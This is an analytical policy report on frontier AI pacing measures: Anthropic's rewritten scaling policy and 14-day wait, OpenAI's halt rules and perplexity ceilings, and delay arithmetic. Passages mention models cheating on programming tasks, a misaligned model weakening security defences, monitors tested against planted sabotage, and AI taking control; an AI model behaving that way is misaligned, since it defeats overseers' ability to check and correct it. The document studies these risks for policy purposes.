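Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. Its rivals' most capable models may be unreleased, and their internal safeguards are even harder to judge from outside. Anthropic also no longer has to match its careful competitors if even one competitor near the frontier is careless. Mowshowitz thinks the most likely case is that a strong competitor has worse safety measures, and he presumes that Anthropic would then go ahead.

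Even a clear lead may allow only a short delay. If Anthropic is two months ahead and needs three months to prepare its safety argument, its promise to delay will lapse at least a month before the argument is ready.

The appendix also covers the case where a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic would make a "significant effort" to match it, but wouldn't necessarily delay anything in the meantime.

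Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) states, in a passage added in April 2026, that the company can still take precautions outside the listed situations and "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. Anthropic has therefore not ruled out pausing alone. But the passage does not specify what would trigger or end a pause, and Anthropic could satisfy it by considering a pause and deciding against one.

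### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic doesn't regard the old policy as a failure. It had hoped the promise would force its own staff to take safeguards seriously and encourage other companies to follow, and both happened to some extent. To meet the standard for its third safety level, Anthropic built better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and it activated that level's safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one.

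Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would help convince governments and other companies that a danger was real, but it found itself in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A large laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish. Meanwhile, American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

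Anthropic's last reason is that one company may be unable to meet the higher standards alone. It argues that if it stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It cites the research organisation RAND, which judged the security needed against the most capable state attackers to be "currently not possible". This example is weaker than it seems, because RAND was describing its fifth security level, whereas version 2.2 required at minimum a standard that Williams and Freund equate with the fourth. Anthropic did expect that it might eventually need more than this minimum, so the difficulty was real, but the old policy did not yet require the level that RAND judged impossible.

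Uncertainty about whether a model has crossed a threshold is a better reason to doubt that a pause would persuade anyone than to drop the promise to pause. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it, so uncertainty led to stronger safeguards. Under the current policy, the promises in the appendix take effect only if Anthropic determines that its models have crossed the research threshold, so they don't apply while it remains unsure.

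### The dispute over the change

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, according to Williams and Freund, has also defended it in a personal capacity. He accepts that Anthropic let people believe it had bound itself to pause, but argues that the old promise distorted the company's assessments of its models. If Anthropic had declared a model past one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to slow down at great cost and, he believed, with little benefit to the public. Staff therefore felt strong pressure to conclude that models had not reached those thresholds. Karnofsky doesn't think their conclusions were unreasonable, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

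He also doubts that a unilateral pause would help in present conditions. Anthropic could spend a long time unable either to show that its models were safe or to convince outsiders that they were dangerous. He expects that pausing during that time would make Anthropic look alarmist and encourage its rivals. He can imagine circumstances in which a unilateral pause would be right, but has little confidence that anyone could define them in advance. He would rather set ambitious but achievable goals, because staff can plan for them.

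Karnofsky doesn't believe that any frontier developer would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. Yet the pressure he describes around declaring a threshold crossed suggests that Anthropic's staff either expected the company to keep its promise or feared the embarrassment if it didn't. Either way, the promise was affecting decisions, so this part of his defence supports the other side. The pressure distorted judgements because the people assessing the models worked for the company that would face the consequences of an unwelcome answer. Anthropic could have reduced this distortion by giving the judgement to outsiders and leaving the promise in place, although the company says that no well-established organisations exist for reviewing its reports.

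Williams and Freund were rather negative about the rewrite at first but became more positive as they studied it. They had already thought a pause unlikely, and they would rather a company admit its limits than leave in place a promise it won't honour. They also value the new information about models in internal use. They mainly worry that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps government intervention, and they don't expect the same effect if Anthropic reports that risk is high. Other companies might also cite Anthropic's example to weaken their own promises without publishing anything more.

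They point out that Anthropic could have promised more without waiting for anyone else. It could have set minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, or required board approval before deploying any model above a certain level of ability. Neither would have reduced its lead much. It is hard to dismiss these suggestions by appealing to collective action, because that argument applies only to safeguards that put a company at a serious disadvantage.

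Mowshowitz is much more critical, objecting that the policy contains no gate a model must pass before release and that Anthropic judges the strength of its own argument. A company that badly wants to proceed can always find an argument that convinces it. Version 3.0 does have the Responsible Scaling Officer approve relevant development and deployment decisions, so a gate of sorts exists, but it has no fixed standard for a model to meet.

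Mowshowitz's more important objection is that most of Anthropic's planned measures don't address the central danger of automated research, which is that capabilities may rise so fast that methods which worked on one model fail on the next. Those measures guard against theft, misuse and bad behaviour that a model already shows. Anthropic's logs and alignment assessments would help detect trouble during such a rise, but nothing it plans would slow it.

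### What Anthropic gave up

Anthropic could always change its policy with the board's approval, so the old promise was never a guarantee. It could still have influenced the company's plans while it was in force, just as officials have to plan around a spending limit until the government repeals it.

As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic's policy used to start from strict safeguards, which the company would lower only if competitors weren't adopting similar ones. The rewritten policy starts from weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. When little is known about competitors, the weaker safeguards therefore stay in place, where the old policy would have kept the strict ones.

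The old policy was also slow to change. Karnofsky had pressed for the rewrite for about a year before it appeared. If a new generation of models arrived every two months, a promise that took a year to undo would cover six generations, which might be most of crunch time. But it would be rash to count on such a delay, because Anthropic can move quickly when it wants to. It revised the new policy four times between February and July 2026, though those changes were much smaller.

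The most practical loss is preparation for a pause. In 2023 Anthropic promised to arrange its finances so that it could afford one, and in version 2.2 it promised to rehearse incidents that included pausing training. Version 3.0 contains neither promise. A company that has committed next year's revenue to new data centres, or promised customers a better model by spring, may be unable to pause even if its leaders want to. Mowshowitz worries that Anthropic will no longer be ready to pause and so won't consider it. The argument about rivals doesn't justify this omission, since a company can prepare for a pause without falling behind them.

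### OpenAI's promise compared with Anthropic's

Williams and Freund count eleven other companies with frameworks similar to Anthropic's. Of the two leading American companies compared here, OpenAI makes the firmer promise to halt. In a passage quoted in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), OpenAI commits to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards" for that level. This commitment applies whether or not OpenAI is in the lead.

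The only explicit condition for ending the halt is that OpenAI write the standards down. But OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* adds that models at the Critical level need safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, so OpenAI must also meet the standards it writes.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* allows the company to lower its own requirements if it can confirm that another developer has produced a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

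| Once a model crosses the research threshold | Anthropic | OpenAI, High level | OpenAI, Critical level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise to halt or delay development | Only if it has a clear lead, or if all close competitors have strong safeguards and it has yet to match them | None | Yes, whether or not it is in the lead |
| What it needs before continuing | A strong argument that risk is contained if it leads; safeguards that match competitors' if theirs are strong | Safeguards before deployment, and tighter security | Written standards for safeguards and security, and adequate safeguards during development |
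| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and Trust if marginal risk plays a major role | OpenAI's leadership, advised by its Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leadership, advised by its Safety Advisory Group |
| Effect of a careless rival | No promise to delay if the rival is close | May lower its requirements, but must stay more protective than the rival | May lower its requirements, but must stay more protective than the rival |

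The OpenAI columns may soon be out of date. In August 2026 the company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared a new version of its framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

The two companies treat careless rivals differently, which could matter in a close race. OpenAI's exception requires its safeguards to remain better than those of the rival whose conduct it cites. Anthropic expects to lead the industry in reducing risk, but if a close rival has weak safeguards, Anthropic's appendix doesn't require the company to do better than that rival before continuing.

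## Waiting periods and delayed training runs

A promise to halt at a threshold only takes effect once somebody decides that a model has crossed it. A company can avoid some disputes over that decision by promising a delay for every new frontier model, whether or not anyone thinks the model is dangerous. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a recurring delay of this kind and a one-off postponement, neither of which depends on what rivals do. It will keep each new frontier model out of capability research for 14 days after training, and it has put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

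In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents Anthropic's commitments as first steps that the company hopes to formalise over time. The essay also outlines legislation that would require all frontier developers to wait much longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic has promised that for 14 days it will not apply any model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". The mathematical statistician Olle Häggström, a critic of the plan, quotes the promise in full in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post about the essay, reports that safety and security staff can use the model from the start.

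| Part | 14-day wait | Pretraining delay | Proposed legal wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier | None: Anthropic chose to delay this one run | A frontier model has significantly greater capabilities |
| Required action | Keep the model out of capability research | Hold back pretraining of the next model | Keep the model from enhancing later frontier models |
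| Size or duration | 14 days | At least six weeks, from November to January | 60 to 90 days at first |
| Condition for ending it | None beyond the passage of time | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress on safety and security | None beyond the passage of time, but an agency could lengthen the wait |
| Who checks | Nobody named | Anthropic | A government agency and embedded evaluators |
| Escape clause | None stated, but Anthropic calls the wait an experiment | None stated | None stated |

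Because the wait is an experiment, Anthropic could presumably end it without breaking its promise. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company may also lengthen the wait over time. It is not obliged to do so. METR's staff now have employee-like access at Anthropic and might notice if researchers used a model before the wait ended, though the promise gives them no role in enforcing it.

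Anthropic will extend the pretraining delay if safety and security progress falls short by January, but it judges that progress itself. Its standard, being "satisfied", is as open to interpretation as the "adequate" time Amodei asked for in September. He credits the delay with helping staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in the company's systems, though the count alone doesn't show how much harder it has become to steal a model. He also said that no safety incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay.

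### How much progress a wait costs

During a wait, staff continue their research with the old model, so the company loses only the difference between what the new model would have contributed and what the old one does. A simple calculation, made for this report, gives a rough estimate of that loss.

Suppose research runs at speed *a* with the old model and speed *b* with the new one, both relative to the company's historical pace. In a wait of *W* days, the company makes *aW* days' worth of progress, when it could have made *bW*. Afterwards it works at speed *b*, so it needs (*bW* − *aW*) ÷ *b* days to make up the difference:

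*delay = W × (1 − a/b)*

METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, which suggests setting *a* at 2. If the next model raised the speed to 3, which is only a guess, a 14-day wait would delay progress by 4.7 days and a 90-day wait would delay it by 30. METR's estimate is uncertain, but for a given wait, the delay depends only on the ratio of the new speed to the old.

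| Speed with the new model, if the old one gives 2 | Cost of 14 days | Cost of 60 days | Cost of 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 1.3 days | 5.5 days | 8.2 days |
| 3 | 4.7 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 4 | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 | 11.2 days | 48 days | 72 days |

The same wait slows progress more when the new model is a big leap over the old one. This is useful in a safety measure because a big leap is also when people have the most to learn about the new model. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the chain reaction. The comparison is only partly fair, because operators can push control rods in until the reaction stops, while a 14-day wait delays each model by at most 14 days.

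The calculation assumes that staff would otherwise have started using the new model on the first day. If they normally spend five days on tests and setup, the wait adds only nine days, and the resulting delay falls to three days. The calculation also assumes that the new model is fully useful as soon as the wait ends. If researchers need time to learn what it can do, the delay will be longer.

A long wait can also last until the next model is finished. Suppose a company would need 60 days to build a successor with its newest model, at speed 3, and 90 days with the old one, at speed 2. Under a 90-day wait, it would finish the successor with the old model just as the newer one became available, so the newer one would contribute nothing to its own successor. A longer wait wouldn't delay that successor any further, but it would delay the generation after it. Stopping all work for 90 days would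 cause a much longer delay, stretching the cycle from 60 days to 150 rather than to 90.

### Stockpiled ideas and scarce computing power

A company can reduce its loss by using the wait for work that the old model does well and saving problems that need the new model for later. Researchers would also keep thinking of experiments, and the new model could work through the backlog after the wait. If this planning raised the effective speed during the wait from 2 to 2.5 without slowing anything afterwards, the company would lose 2.3 days of progress instead of 4.7 in a 14-day wait, and 15 instead of 30 in a 90-day wait.

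The wait also delays research less if computing power is the bottleneck, because a better model can't speed up research much when every processor is already busy with experiments that take a fixed time to run. The first row of the table, where the new model raises the speed only from 2 to 2.2, is close to this case, and there the 14-day wait sets research back by little more than a day. The wait would then be almost no burden to Anthropic, but it would also do almost nothing to slow its research.

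A cap on the share of its computing power that a company may spend on capability research would do more in that situation. elifland and romeo (2026) judge such caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, a forum post connected with the AI Futures Project. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has longer-term benefits.

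A new model can still matter when computing power is scarce. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much processor time as the best human experts, so a model that chooses experiments well can relieve the shortage. To apply the formula, one would need to know how much a newer model would improve on Opus 5.5 in this respect, and nobody outside the companies is likely to know that in time.

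### Results from a fuller model

The formula covers one wait, but a company would go through several before AI could do all of its research. The AI Futures Project's computer model of how AI progress feeds back into AI research can add up the effects of these waits. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used it to estimate how much each measure would delay the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work.

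The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. These estimates are medians from wide distributions. For the longer wait, Lifland generously assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and apply to every incremental improvement in a model.

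Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, as Lifland did, so the agreement between them is not independent confirmation. They say the delays are modest because research continues with a model that is only slightly behind, which is also the reasoning behind the formula.

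Gould and Bostock compare their result with Amodei's own argument from September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A 60-day wait would provide about a third of one extra year. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, a full year would require a wait of nearly six months. The wait would probably have to be longer, because in their results each day of the 60-day wait added less delay than each day of the 14-day wait. Lifland welcomes waiting periods but wants them to be longer than 90 days. The AI Futures Project has suggested a version in which companies could use only models at least nine months old for AI research.

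The pretraining delay has even less effect by this measure. It lasts three times as long as the 14-day wait, but Lifland's modelling suggests that it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic is delaying a single run while continuing its research, so the run can use six more weeks of ideas when it starts in January. Anthropic may also be able to run other experiments on some of the processors it had set aside for pretraining.

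Amodei nevertheless calls six weeks "substantial". His reason, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), is that the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. He is measuring how much of its lead Anthropic gives up, which could well be half, whereas Lifland is measuring how much later dangerous AI arrives. On these estimates, the pretraining delay comes close to being a large commercial sacrifice that postpones dangerous AI very little. Its value depends mostly on what safety work Anthropic's staff complete before January.

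### Häggström's 84 days

Häggström says he can hardly find words for how inadequate the 14-day wait is. He assumes that six more generations of Claude remain before Anthropic loses the ability to stop its AI from taking control, that research stands still during each wait, and that no backlog of ideas builds up. The waits would then delay that loss of control by 6 × 14 = 84 days, or a little under three months. He calls these assumptions optimistic and suspects that six generations may be far too high an estimate.

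On his assumption of six generations, the formula gives a maximum gain of 84 days, which Anthropic would reach only if the old model contributed nothing during the waits. The six waits gain 28 days if each generation makes research one and a half times as fast as the last, and 42 days if each doubles the speed. Gould and Bostock's 37 days falls between the two. His objection is therefore stronger than he made it, because his arithmetic assumes a complete halt, which Anthropic hasn't promised.

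The number of generations has only a modest effect on how much time the waits gain. Suppose that research becomes a hundred times faster over the whole period. With six equal steps, each generation is about 2.15 times as fast as the one before, and the waits gain 45 days in total. With twelve smaller steps there are twice as many waits, but each gains less time because successive generations are closer in speed, and the total rises only to 54 days. So even if Häggström has miscounted the generations, 14-day waits are unlikely to gain much more than two months in total.

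He sees some value in three extra months of life, but he objects that Anthropic has better options, including abandoning the project, and that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do. Someone who thinks disaster is much less likely, or who expects a rival to take Anthropic's place, won't accept that conclusion, but they should still accept that the 14-day wait adds little time.

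### The case for a small first step

Anthropic can concede most of this arithmetic, since Amodei described the wait as a "first small step". He argues that even a limited delay prevents a new model from starting on the next generation straight away. A company that has never kept its best model from its own researchers will also learn from trying, because it has to decide who may use the model and how to separate safety research from capability research. It is better to find the mistakes in a 14-day trial than under a 90-day legal requirement. Lifland, who wants much longer waits, also sees value in the practice.

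Amodei also hopes that other companies will copy what Anthropic does, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done so. This favours a small step, because rivals are more likely to copy a measure that delays each model by five days than one that delays it by thirty. But if they copy the 14-day version and regard the matter as settled, the industry will have adopted a waiting period that Amodei considers too short for the law.

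The wait also leaves time to test a model before it can influence its successor. A 14-day wait contains ten business days, the same number METR had for its capability tests of Claude Opus 5.5 and half the 20 usually recommended. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the published norms, including the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks. The AEF-1 standard gives the same figure for substantially novel systems. METR had access to GPT-5 for four weeks before its release in 2025 and spent three of them actively evaluating it, a week longer than a 14-day wait would allow.

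Testers can gain some time by starting on a nearly finished version of the model. But annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, expects more capable models to have problems that short tests are less likely to reveal, such as problems that arise when many copies work together or when a model has a long memory. Two weeks is also too short to watch an agent complete a month-long project. The appropriate wait may therefore grow as models improve, while Anthropic's stays at 14 days unless the company changes it. The wait does not require Anthropic to run any tests, and it ends on schedule regardless of any test results.

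In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) proposes that no model may help to build its successor until the public has been able to use it for at least 90 days. He argues that millions of users would find problems that a company's testers miss, and that governments would see what the company has. Without such a rule, he expects the gap between internal and public models to widen, because releasing a model takes work that does not speed up research. Under this rule, Anthropic's current pause on releasing new frontier models would also keep those models out of its capability research.

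Patel argues that if a company doesn't trust its safeguards enough to release a model to the public, it has even less reason to trust that model to build the next one. This is persuasive for misalignment, but less so for misuse. A public model has to withstand repeated attempts by strangers to extract instructions for a biological weapon, while a model that only the company's researchers can use faces far fewer such attempts. A model could therefore be too dangerous to release but still fairly safe to use internally. Patel's rule would still stop the company from using it to build the next model, which would slow progress further but wouldn't always make the company safer.

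### Which models the wait covers

Anthropic's wait applies to a model that advances "the frontier", which could mean Anthropic's own best model or the best in the industry. On the second reading, Anthropic could use a new model without waiting if OpenAI already had a better one, even if the new model were much better than anything Anthropic's researchers had used before. The first reading fits the purpose of the wait better, because the feedback loop inside Anthropic depends on which models its own staff can use.

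Amodei's proposed law would cover models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so it needs a baseline for comparison. A company could release five internal updates, each 10% better than the last by some measure, and claim that none was a significant advance, even though together they would amount to a 61% improvement. annawang's version prevents this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed its wait. The fifth update would then count as 61% better, and the company would have to wait.

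A rule could avoid judgements about capability by measuring the computing power used in training. Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, introduced in California on 8 December 2026, takes this approach. As Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analyzing SB 27*, the bill would impose a waiting period, of a length still to be decided, on models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. They support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, but they worry that companies would do their research with smaller models. Training methods are improving so fast that a new model below the limit can probably outperform an older, larger model that has completed a wait of several months.

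### Which work counts as capability research

Amodei wants a line somewhere between routine help, such as writing code to filter data, and a model that builds its own successor. Anthropic's promise excludes research "aimed at" improving capabilities, so the line depends on the research's purpose. Under the proposed law it would depend on the effect, because a company could not use the model to enhance the capabilities of later ones.

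Testing research by its purpose and testing it by its effect can give different answers. Suppose an alignment team uses the new model to find out why an older one cheats on programming tasks, and the fix makes later models both more honest and better at programming. This is safety research under Anthropic's wording, but it could be a violation under a strict reading of the proposed law. Testing by effect would restrict more useful safety work, while testing by purpose makes it easy for a team to overstate how much its work serves safety.

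The exemption for safety and security work is also hard to reconcile with the concern that the new model might be misaligned. A misaligned model doing security work could learn how the company's defences work or weaken them. If the only concern is that progress is too fast, there is no harm in letting the model start on safety research immediately. annawang's proposal is stricter and would allow only safety *testing* during the wait, so people would examine the model but it wouldn't yet do any work for them.

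Work done during the wait could also help capability research afterward. For example, a model might spend its first 14 days producing training data for a safety project, and the capability team might then use that data on day 15. Anthropic's promise covers how it uses the model but includes nothing about the model's output. SB 27 would also restrict using that output to improve frontier training.

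### Whether earlier versions count

During training, a developer regularly saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. One saved a week before the end may be almost as capable as the finished model. Anthropic's 14 days begin "after training", and that wording does not rule out using a late checkpoint for capability research before training ends. If researchers did so for two weeks and then switched back to the old model for the next two, the wait would change the order of their work more than its speed. This would defeat the purpose of the wait, and there is no evidence that Anthropic intends it, but the promise would be stronger if it covered all of the model's checkpoints.

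The end of training is also open to interpretation. If the 14 days ran from the end of pretraining, they could expire during post-training, before the model was finished. SB 27 would avoid this by counting from the last change to a model's weights. But if a company then discovered a dangerous flaw, retraining the model even slightly to correct it would restart the wait, so staff would have a reason to put off the correction.

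annawang would have the developer send an outside auditor a hash of each checkpoint, a short code calculated from its exact weights. The auditor could later confirm which version the company was using without ever holding a copy. Staff could use a checkpoint only after a set number of days, starting at ten and perhaps rising to 90, although the developer could go on training it in the meantime. annawang decided against blocking further training because developers would then save fewer checkpoints for testing, and would accumulate better algorithms to use when training resumed. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident, for example if a harmful model was already causing damage and only a newly corrected one could counter it.

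## Limits on how capable a model may become

A waiting period delays each new model's help with the next, but it does not limit how capable the models eventually become. OpenAI proposed such a limit on 30 November 2026, the day Anthropic announced its 14-day wait. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, asked frontier developers to agree on capability ceilings, which are levels that no model may pass until its developer has shown that stated safeguards work.

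### What OpenAI proposed

Altman and Brockman want "evolving limits" on how far superintelligence (AI much more capable than people) may exceed human ability. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

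Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, when companies should adopt it, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that didn't comply. They also don't say how well the safeguards must work. If the test is whether a monitoring system catches sabotage planted by testers, requiring it to catch 90% of attempts is a much weaker standard than requiring 99.9%. The rate of false alarms matters too. If a company's agents carry out a million tasks a day, a system that wrongly flags one task in a thousand gives staff a thousand false alarms to investigate daily.

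Downes (2026), who writes about online learning, calls OpenAI's proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh if the evidence required to raise the limit stays fixed, because a limit that rises only when safeguards improve still restrains the company. But this evidence is the vaguest part of the proposal, and without a clear standard, a company under commercial pressure could raise the limit whenever its models approached it.

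OpenAI has not promised to observe a capability ceiling on its own. It argues that companies should share the same rules so that cautious ones don't fall behind. Its existing promise to halt at the Critical level doesn't depend on other companies agreeing to shared rules.

### How perplexity works

A ceiling needs a scale, and OpenAI suggests perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Models process text in tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of one. To calculate perplexity, testers give the model a text it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. They take the natural logarithm of each probability, reverse the sign and average the results. As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, this average is the log-perplexity, which researchers also call the loss. Perplexity is its exponential:

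*perplexity = exp[−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N]*

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *p₁* to *p_N* are their probabilities. If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 to the four tokens of a text, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 1.39. Their average is 1.04, so the perplexity is exp(1.04), or about 2.83. The model's uncertainty at each token was roughly equivalent to a choice among 2.83 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0, but no model could achieve this on real text because writers make choices that nobody could foresee.

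A model that predicts text well can also compress it, by giving the shortest codes to the tokens it assigns the highest probability. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit and one with a probability of 1/4 takes two, so the four tokens in the example take six bits.

### Why Pachocki favours it

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested the measure eight days before Altman and Brockman's post. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes mainly from training a compressor on a very large amount of data, and that other techniques mostly harness that intelligence. Someone who wants warning of new abilities should therefore track how well the compressor performs.

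One advantage of perplexity is that it may reflect abilities nobody has thought to test, because predicting the next line of a program or a proof can require many different skills. It also has no maximum score that models soon reach, unlike the test of research ability that OpenAI had to replace.

Using perplexity also avoids having to judge how much of an acceleration is due to AI, as Anthropic's threshold for automated research requires. A model's perplexity is the same whether people or other models found the improvements behind it. Pachocki would like a shared benchmark that works at any degree of automation, and he thinks AI could conceivably bring many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

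The usual alternative is to count the computing power used in training, as SB 27 would, but that doesn't account for improvements in algorithms. Even critics of perplexity, including Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, consider it a far better measure of capability than training compute.

OpenAI wants to limit how far AI exceeds human ability, but a log-perplexity of 0.70 doesn't show how a model compares with a human engineer or biologist. Developers would have to make that comparison separately, and repeat it if they wanted to loosen the limit as people became more capable.

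### OpenAI's published record

Pachocki published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code, even though this revealed OpenAI's progress to competitors. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know what they will be. That range corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, which means each token is as uncertain as a coin toss.

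*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, METR, 2026) plots OpenAI's scores against model release dates and fits two line segments. The published data cover 13 models, and the fit leaves out an unreleased internal one. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. METR points out that standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown instead. Under those laws, each further reduction in loss takes a larger multiple of computing power than the last.

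The sevenfold figure depends heavily on the slow period before the break. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that OpenAI's scores hardly moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Progress in those years came mostly from post-training. The earlier step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 lowered log-perplexity by 0.08 in a year or less, which is at least half the 2026 pace. The recent pace is therefore less exceptional than the sevenfold figure suggests.

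*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a forum post, offers an ordinary explanation for the break. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and Brockman described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI could then apply computing power that it had previously been unable to use well. gw doesn't claim to be certain, but thinks METR should have treated this as the default explanation. If gw is right, the fall should slow once OpenAI has caught up, whereas an acceleration driven by AI research should continue. There is less than a year of data, which is too little to tell which is happening.

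The measurements could also be misleading. Mowshowitz reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the graph is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI's sample is small. Ord has also objected that OpenAI tests on code, which makes up a larger share of newer models' training data. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested openly available models and found similar results on code, web pages and other text. This weakens the objection about code, though Ivanov didn't test OpenAI's own models.

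Broader measures of capability don't show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR note from 5 December that offers a hypothesis for why. Models may differ in how well they use additional output, a skill that perplexity doesn't capture but a test that lets a model reason at length does.

How soon a ceiling would matter depends on which side of the dispute is right. A developer with a model at 0.76 would reach 0.70 in less than five months at the 2026 pace, but would need nearly three years at the earlier pace. At the 2026 pace, companies that spend six months negotiating a limit of 0.70 might pass it before they agree.

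### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing its own loss curve and offering to work with OpenAI on shared measures. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also gave three reasons why loss alone would make a poor ceiling.

Loss misses much of what makes models capable. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which they set a model tasks and strengthen whatever behaviour scores well. It has brought large gains in capability with almost no change in loss. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) collects Kaplan's examples, which compare loss with an index of capability:

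| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A ceiling at 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could game the measure. Under a ceiling, a company would want its model to look worse at prediction than it is. If it trained a model to give one token in every hundred a probability of one in a million instead of one half, log-perplexity would rise by 0.13, and a model at 0.76 would appear to be at 0.89, close to GPT-4. If those tokens were of little practical use, the model would be almost as capable as before. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never produces the letter Z,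 which has infinite perplexity but could be capable of anything else.

In the forum post and discussion *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) argues that a company could easily sabotage its score on purpose, but that most other plausible measures are easier to game. The sabotage objection is strongest if companies know the test text and nobody inspects their training. An outside body could keep the text secret and check the training code for deliberate distortions.

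Kaplan expects that a limit on pretraining loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. In *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier* (2026), Mowshowitz agrees and says that more reinforcement learning reliably makes alignment worse. Kaplan's alignment scores support this, but he calls them only suggestive.

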